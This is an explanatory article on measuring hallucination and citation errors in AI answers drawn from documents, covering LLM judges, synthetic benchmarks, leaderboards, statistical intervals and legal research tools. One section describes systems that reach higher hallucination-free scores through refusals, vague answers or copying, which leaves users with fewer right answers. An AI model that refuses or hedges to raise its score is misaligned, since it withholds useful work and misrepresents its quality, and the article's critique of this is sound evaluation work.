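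GPT-5.4 labelled 99% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated with the first prompt and 59% with the second, compared with a human rate of 51%. The change of prompt made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, whose rates were 54% and 52%. Researchers therefore still need to check which definition a judge is applying, even when they use a more capable one.

For questions about a supplied report, the stricter prompt has the right aim. GPT-5.4's 99% may not be a mistake by that standard, because the references were so short that almost any elaboration would go beyond them. Valjakka and colleagues had no human labels for that definition and leave the comparison to future work. A judge of answers from a report is more likely to make the opposite error and accept a true statement that the report doesn't contain. The human labels used to test the judge have to follow the same rule as the rate it is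 meant to produce.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate it reports. The answers it flags are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

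If a judge flags 20% of answers and has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the true hallucination rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75, or about 13%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 133 contain a hallucination. The judge correctly flags 113 of them and wrongly flags 87 of the 867 clean answers, for a total of 200 flags.

The correction becomes unreliable when hallucinations are rare. If only 2% of answers contain one, the same judge flags 11.5%, and most of those flags are false alarms. If its specificity were 88.5% instead of 90%, the corrected estimate would be zero. To measure a specificity of 90% to within two percentage points, researchers need about 860 human-checked clean answers. With 100, the margin is about six points.

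The judge's error rate also has to be measured in the same unit as the reported hallucination rate, whether that is claims or answers. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims will wrongly fail about 18% of answers that contain ten supported claims and no unsupported ones, if its mistakes are independent.

Comparing models raises a more serious problem, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Data published by Valjakka and colleagues show this effect. In this table, the judge is GPT-5-mini, with the prompt that matched the human labels. The last column applies the correction using the judge's average sensitivity (83.5%) and specificity (88.4%) over all 900 answers.

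| Model that wrote the answers | Clean answers wrongly flagged | Human rate | Judge's rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 of 186 | 38.0% | 34.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 of 166 | 44.7% | 42.7% | 43.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 of 147 | 51.0% | 53.7% | 58.5% |

The correction makes Llama's rate slightly more accurate but the other two less accurate. Mistral's true rate is 13 points higher than Gemma's. The gap is 19 points using the judge's labels and more than 26 after the correction. The formula applies the same false-positive rate of about 12% to every model, but the judge wrongly flags 6% of Gemma's clean answers and 22% of Mistral's. Mistral's answers were longer, which may have given the judge more to flag.

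The remedy is to label a sample of answers from every model and correct each rate separately. This requires much of the human work that automatic measurement would save, but still far fewer labels than checking every answer by hand. Researchers who have only one labelled sample should be wary of ranking models whose rates are close.

### Documents built from known facts

Another way to avoid annotators is to start with the facts and write the documents afterwards. Roig (2026) used this method, RIKER, in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* A program fills a database with invented people, organisations and events, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. It also generates questions from the database, so it has the right answer to each one and can score a model without a human or an automatic judge.

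Some of the questions are traps that ask about someone or something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The only right response is to say that the information isn't there. Roig calls the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong its fabrication rate.

An annotator would have to read the whole input to confirm that something is missing, but the program already has a complete list of what the documents contain.

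Roig tested 35 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, in late 2025. The inputs were 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, or about 80, 320 and 500 pages. These are the fabrication rates for four of the models:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
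| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate at the two shorter lengths, and Qwen3 Next had the lowest at 200,000 tokens. The lowest rate was almost nine times higher on the longest inputs than on the shortest, but this compares different models, because only 11 were tested on the longest inputs and GLM 4.5 wasn't one of them. Comparing each model with itself is fairer. Most models fabricated more as the input grew. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the rate rose by about three percentage points for Qwen3 Next and by more than 60 for GLM 4.6. A few models, including Llama 3.1 8B, fabricated less with longer inputs. A model's result on a short document is therefore a poor guide to its result on a long one.

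All these figures somewhat understate hallucination rates, because Roig reports the lowest rate at any of four temperature settings for each model and length. At the setting that gave GLM 4.5 its best overall accuracy, its rate at 32,000 tokens was 1.88%. The median rate across models at that length was about 25%.

The 1.19% fabrication rate covers only the trap questions, so it also doesn't mean that 98.81% of ordinary answers are free of hallucinations. A model can be good at finding facts and still fabricate answers when a fact is missing. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of questions about a single document correctly, but their fabrication rates were 3.37% and 49.50%. These two models would score nearly the same on a test that included only questions the document answers.

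Real reports are harder in ways that templates are unlikely to reproduce. A company may describe a target vaguely, restate last year's emissions in a footnote or give two figures that cover different sets of factories. Each question in the test has one stored answer, so nobody has to judge whether "four times a year" supports "every quarter". The documents are all in English. The longer inputs contain more documents, so the test is more like searching a company's files than reading one long report. Apart from cost, its main advantage over real reports is that the facts are invented, so a model can't have memorised them.

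RIKER doesn't score citations, but its method would work for them. The program has a record of which document contains each fact, so it could check a model's citations as easily as it checks the answers.

### Published rates for recent models

The AI company Vectara runs a leaderboard based on an automatic judge. Each model summarises articles from a collection that the company keeps private, and the judge estimates how many of the summaries contain something the article doesn't support. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, there are more than 7,700 articles of between 50 and 24,000 words. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* lists these results, among others:

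| Model | Hallucination rate in summaries |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |

The leaderboard was last updated in May 2026, so it lacks newer models such as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced that September. The small gaps between the last three models in the table are also hard to interpret without the judge's error rates for each. A judge with a specificity of 95% would give a model that never hallucinated a hallucination rate of 5%, close to the best result here.

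The choice of test can affect a measured hallucination rate more than the choice of model. In August 2025, an earlier version of Vectara's leaderboard, copied by Ecosyste.ms, gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high a rate of 0.8%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.52% for the same model on another leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that this second leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries, and that its judge sees examples of hallucinations marked by people. Vectara has since switched to harder articles and a newer judge, so its higher rates in 2026 don't mean that models have got worse.

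Models of the GPT-5 generation scored 62% to 74% for faithfulness to source documents on Google's factuality benchmark, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

Developers sometimes measure something narrower in their own reports. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 with prompts that referred to missing material, such as a document that nobody had attached. The model responded honestly 91.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Claude Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) gives these figures but at one point mistakenly calls them hallucination rates of around 90%. The models invented something in roughly 8% and 6% of cases, respectively. The test resembles RIKER's trap questions, except that the whole document is missing instead of one fact.

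Neither Anthropic's test nor Vectara's leaderboard measures whether a model cites the right passages. Vectara publishes each model's hallucination rate, the share of articles it agreed to summarise and the average length of its summaries. A developer choosing a model for a system like ChatReport could use these results to compare content errors in summaries, but would have to measure citation errors separately.

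## What a hallucination-free rate can and cannot show

ChatReport's rates come from 110 answers per model, so a different sample of reports could have changed them by several points. Even an exact rate would show only how often a report supports the answers, not whether the answers are true, complete or worth reading.

### How far chance could have moved the rates

A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples and high rates because, unlike a simple "plus or minus" margin, it never goes above 100%:

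interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that passed, *n* is the number of answers, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. These are the results for the counts reconstructed from the percentages that Ni and colleagues published:

| Rate | ChatGPT, June 2023 | GPT-4, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No content error | 83.6% (76–89%) | 69.1% (60–77%) |
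| Correct sources, among answers with no content error | 75.0% (65–83%) | 72.4% (61–81%) |
| Neither error | 62.7% (53–71%) | 50.0% (41–59%) |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's lead on content, since the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 25 points. The two models' separate intervals overlap slightly, but overlap is a poor test because the true rates could match only if both samples were off in opposite directions. On sources, ChatGPT could be anywhere from 10 points behind to 16 points ahead, so the study gives no reason to prefer either model. Its lead on the joint rate is borderline, with an interval from roughly zero to 25 points.

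All these intervals account only for sampling error, not for how strict the annotators were. Depending on how the disputed answers alone were judged, ChatGPT's content rate could have been anywhere from about 77% to 90%.

### Ten reports are not 110 separate tests

The Wilson formula treats the answers as independent, but they come from ten reports, with eleven answers about each. If a report has a confusing layout or hardly mentions climate, several answers about it may contain errors for the same reason. Later answers about that report then add less information than the first.

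Statisticians describe this with a correlation. It is 0 if answers about the same report are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all pass or all fail together. With *m* answers about each report, the sample carries about as much information as this many independent answers:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation)

For a correlation of 0.1, this gives 110 / (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 55. The content intervals widen to 72–91% for ChatGPT and 56–80% for GPT-4. The interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 30 points, so it now includes zero.

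The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. The real value would have to be estimated from the released labels, grouped by report. If it were 0.3, the 110 answers would be worth only about 28 independent answers. This is a good reason for future studies to use more reports and ask fewer questions about each. Two questions about each of 55 reports would also give 110 answers, but with a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth 100 independent answers.

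### Two models, the same questions

The calculation so far also treats the two models' answers as unrelated, although both answered the same questions about the same reports. This discards information, because a difficult report probably lowers both models' scores, and much of that effect cancels out when the models are compared directly.

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for pass-or-fail labels, counts only the questions that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, these should split about evenly. ChatGPT made 16 fewer content errors, but Ni and colleagues don't report how often both models failed the same question. The table therefore gives the two extremes for that overlap and, in the middle, roughly what would happen if the models' errors were unrelated.

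| Both failed | Only GPT-4 failed | Only ChatGPT failed | Chance of so uneven a split between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16 | 0 | 0.003% |
| 6 | 28 | 12 | About 2% |
| 0 | 34 | 18 | About 4% |

ChatGPT's lead passes the usual 5% threshold in every case, but McNemar's test still treats each question as independent. A more cautious method is to compare the models once per report, which leaves only ten comparisons. ChatGPT would have to win at least nine of them to pass the same threshold, because if the models were equally good, one of them would still win eight or more about 11% of the time. ChatGPT probably was better in this system, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from a 14.5-point gap.

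### A perfect score

Suppose annotators find no errors at all in 110 answers. The observed rate is 100%, but a model that makes an error in 2.7% of its answers would still get through 110 of them without one about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.027)^110 ≈ 0.05

A perfect score on 110 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.7%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of independent answers. If the 110 answers provide only as much information as 55 independent ones, the limit rises to about 5.3%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes roughly 300 independent answers with no errors, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, so no study with a few hundred answers can establish that a product is free of hallucinations.

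### Whether the report is true

The content error rate measures whether answers match the report, so a company's exaggeration doesn't count as an error if the model repeats it accurately. The source numbers may even make the claim look verified.

Ni and colleagues hope to add outside material, such as third-party assessments and opinion surveys. This would help readers but complicate the scoring. If the cement company's report gives a 12% cut in emissions and an outside assessment gives 7%, one of the sources supports an answer with either figure. Annotators would need a rule for which source takes precedence, or would have to expect answers to mention both. The resulting rate wouldn't be comparable with one based on the report alone.

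### What the answer leaves out

An answer can repeat its source accurately and still mislead by leaving something out. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its tests of AI tools for legal research. Lexis+ AI, made by the legal publisher LexisNexis, described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a crime, and cited a court case that discussed the law. The answer didn't mention that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck down the law in that case.

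Magesh and colleagues counted this as a hallucination, and it would also be an error under a strict content rule that penalises missing context. But most omissions leave the remaining statements accurate. If the cement company has an emissions target and a plan to replace its kilns, an answer that mentions only the target is incomplete but has no content error. Ni and colleagues state in a footnote that they analysed the "honesty instead of quality" of answers. Magesh and colleagues counted accurate answers as correct even if they covered only part of the question.

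An expert's list of the relevant facts for each question would help annotators check claims and could also be used to measure omissions. If the list has five facts, an answer that gives two of them and invents nothing has 40% coverage and no content errors. Experts may disagree about which facts belong on the list, so coverage needs its own agreement figure. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats omissions and unsupported claims as equally worth flagging to a human checker, which seems right for long reports as well.

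Some companies now have experts judge usefulness directly. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes a test of CoCounsel Legal, a Thomson Reuters product, on 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an average of six hours each. Lawyers assessed whether the work was correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use, and preferred it to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks. This is closer to what a law firm wants to know than a hallucination rate. But Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, and without a reported hallucination rate, readers can't tell how often the preferred answers contained errors.

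### How much harm an error does

Under ChatReport's rules, writing "every quarter" instead of "four times a year" fails an answer, and so does inventing a net-zero target. A model that fails 10 answers out of 100 through careless wording therefore gets the same rate as one that fails 10 out of 100 by inventing commitments.

The harm also depends on how easily a reader notices the error. Alexander argues that a made-up court case is serious but fairly easy to spot once someone looks it up, and that a real case that doesn't support the claim can be more dangerous because everything about it looks right. Magesh and colleagues make the same point. Software may not help much in catching such errors, since *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes another team's finding that AI agents for checking legal citations are weakest on wrong page references and misrepresented content.

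A severity label could capture some of this, but severity depends on how the answer is used. A wrong year for an emissions cut is minor in a general briefing but serious in a table of company targets. Annotators could judge severity by whether the error would change the conclusion of the person who asked the question. The error in the Walmart answer, which credited a board committee with the managers' annual review, probably would. Researchers could then report the errors that change conclusions separately, rather than combine them into a weighted score whose weights would be hard to defend.

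### Other models and other documents

Ni and colleagues note that OpenAI keeps changing its models, so ChatReport may hallucinate more or less often than they measured. Any product's hallucination rate can change when its model, prompt or search changes, even if its name stays the same. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's responses changed during their study.

A rate measured on one kind of document may not hold for others either. ChatReport's questions came from a standard that many companies had in mind when they wrote their reports, which should make the evidence easier to find. A contract with cross-references or a report full of scanned tables could cause quite different errors. The solution is to test a sample of the documents and questions that people will use, because more answers of the original kind would only make the estimate for that kind more precise.

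### Raising the rate without improving the answers

A developer can raise a hallucination-free rate by making a system less helpful. The following three answers to "What is the company doing about its emissions?" would all pass the content check for the invented cement company.

| Answer | Why it passes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Solar panels power the visitor centre at our head office." | It copies passage 90 word for word. | It leaves out the 12% cut in emissions. |
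| "The company has taken steps on emissions and reports its progress." | Almost any sustainability report would support it. | It gives the reader nothing to use. |
| "I can't answer this question." | It makes no claim about the company. | The evidence was in passage 31. |

The 2023 study of search engines offers some evidence about copying, because the engines with more precise citations seemed less useful (*r* = −0.96). Liu and colleagues also used BLEU, a measure of shared wording, to compare each engine's statements with the sentences annotators picked as evidence. Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the wording closest to its sources, with a score of 44.1. Perplexity scored lowest, at 22.3.

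However, the correlation is based on only four engines. Four unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 4% of the time, and without Bing Chat the correlation weakens to about −0.78. Copying doesn't fully explain the differences in precision either, because YouChat copied more than Perplexity but had less precise citations. And because the correlation compares engines, it doesn't show that an engine's more precise answers tend to be less useful. Even so, a developer who selects for precision alone could easily end up with a system that mostly copies.

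Vague answers are harder to detect because they resemble cautious ones. For example, the criticism that a report "lacks concrete data" recurs in ChatReport's answers and is difficult for an annotator to prove wrong. Counting the specific facts in each answer would help reveal vagueness.

Refusals can raise a model's hallucination-free rate while reducing the number of right answers it gives. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its developer then makes it more cautious, and it refuses 40 questions, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong. That leaves 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The rate rises from 80% to 95% if refusals count as free of hallucinations, or to 92% if they are left out, but users get 25 fewer right answers. That trade may be worthwhile in medicine but not for a first look at a company report, so a study should publish the numbers of right answers,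 wrong answers and refusals.

But refusing to answer doesn't guarantee a better score. NeevaAI declined 22.7% of the queries in the search-engine study, and Liu and colleagues did not find that engines that declined more did better on the queries they answered.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal publishers made unusually strong promises about tools that answer from retrieved documents. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters wrote that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. Magesh and colleagues tested these claims in spring 2024 on Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). They also tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

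The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the main test, so they couldn't pick questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

Their definition of a hallucination differs from the one that applies to answers from a supplied report. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support its claim. The hallucination rate therefore combines legal errors with source errors. They counted a correct answer whose key claims had no citations as incomplete, along with refusals. The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates.

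| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had nearly the same hallucination-free rate, 83%, but Lexis+ AI answered accurately about three times as often. Ask Practical Law AI mostly avoided hallucinating by not giving a full answer, partly because it could search only Thomson Reuters's own practice guides. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4.

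With 202 questions, the 95% intervals for the hallucination rate are about 12–23% for Lexis+ AI and 27–40% for Westlaw, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Answer length is a better explanation, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave Westlaw more opportunities to make an error. As a rough estimate, if errors occurred independently and at a constant rate per word, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would reduce its rate from 33% to about 22% and remove around two-thirds of the gap.

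The two tools also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. For example, Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the Supreme Court had established a rule about repaying fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. A developer couldn't determine from a hallucination rate alone whether to work on the search or on the model.

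One of three people graded each answer. A fourth, who had only the written instructions, independently graded a random sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 41 of them (85.4%; Cohen's kappa 0.77). That is good agreement for such difficult material, but the sample is small, so the confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 73% to 93%. Magesh and colleagues later rechecked all their hallucination labels and got nearly identical results.

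### The publishers' replies

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study, which covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI, had tested the wrong product. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) quotes the company's statement that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't intended for research into primary law. The researchers replied that the company had refused their requests for access to the right product, AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added it to the study. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that AI-Assisted Research did worse than Lexis+ AI.

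After the update, Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask, and that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. In the company's tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements.

This is a reasonable objection to using 33% as the rate for everyday work. Magesh and colleagues say they chose challenging questions and weren't trying to estimate that rate. But unusual questions probably don't explain the whole difference. Across the tools, accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise and lower on the kinds of questions closest to lawyers' real work. Thomson Reuters's reply doesn't include the questions, the grades or a definition of accuracy, so nobody outside the company can check the 90%.

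LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, it also used the study's first version to advertise its lead over Thomson Reuters and explained that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfect answers.

LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations seems to mean only that each link leads to a real document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. That citation was hallucination-free in LexisNexis's sense. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be hallucination-free in this sense.

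LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the study's figures because the products have since changed. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The article also quotes an April 2026 ruling in which a US appeals court criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. Checking only that the cited authorities exist would miss such errors, though one brief can't show how often they occur.

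### One set of answers, two hallucination rates

A hallucination rate can depend more on the evidence used to check the answers than on the model that wrote them. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) had four models answer 100 questions about Ukrainian law and extracted the statutes they cited. A program then looked up each statute in a database built from court decisions and flagged any that were missing. The program checked the same answers against two versions of the database, an early one with about 467,000 citation records and a later one with 331 million.

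With the small database, between 15% and 21% of each model's citations appeared to be hallucinated, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% with the large one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from first place to third, and Amazon's Nova Pro rose from third to first. Ovcharov resampled the questions to see how much the scores varied, and found that they did not reliably distinguish any two models with either database.

The large database was much more accurate. All 54 citations flagged using the small database were to real statute articles. Of the four flagged using the large one, two were to articles numbered past the end of their legal code, one was to a real article that no court in the database had cited, and Ovcharov couldn't classify the last. Ovcharov works for a legal AI company but left its product out of the comparison because the product searched the same court records that supplied the database.

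This test covered only whether a statute exists, not whether it supports the answer. Content checks on company reports depend on which text the annotator sees, so readers cannot interpret a rate without a description of that text.

### A template for reporting the results

This table lists what a study should publish, using ChatReport as the example. The counts are reconstructed, and the wider joint intervals assume a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same report.

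| Item | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the answers | June 28, 2023 | July 6, 2023 |
| Sample | 10 reports, 11 questions each | The same |
| Unit | Whole answer, failed by a single error | The same |
| Evidence base | The whole report, according to the written definition | The same |
| Refusals and absence claims | Not published | Not published |
| No content error | 92 of 110 (76–89%) | 76 of 110 (60–77%) |
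| Correct sources, if no content error | 69 of 92 (65–83%) | 55 of 76 (61–81%) |
| Neither error (joint rate) | 69 of 110 (53–71%) | 55 of 110 (41–59%) |
| Joint interval, allowing for shared reports | 50–74% | 37–63% |
| Agreement before adjudication | Kappa 0.54; counts not published | Kappa 0.21; counts not published |
| Adjudication | Third annotator; number of disputes not published | The same |
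| Questions only this model failed on content | Not published | Not published |
| Omissions and severity | Not measured | Not measured |

The researchers could add most of the missing entries without new measurements, because they must have had the information when they calculated their rates. Omissions and severity take more work to measure, but a study that can't measure them for every answer could do so for a random sample.

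The joint rate is the best choice for a reader who wants only one figure, provided it comes with a description like this: "In June 2023, ChatReport with ChatGPT answered eleven climate questions about each of ten company reports. Annotators found no content error or source error in 69 of the 110 answers (63%). The 95% interval is 53–71%, or about 50–74% if answers about the same report tend to fail together."
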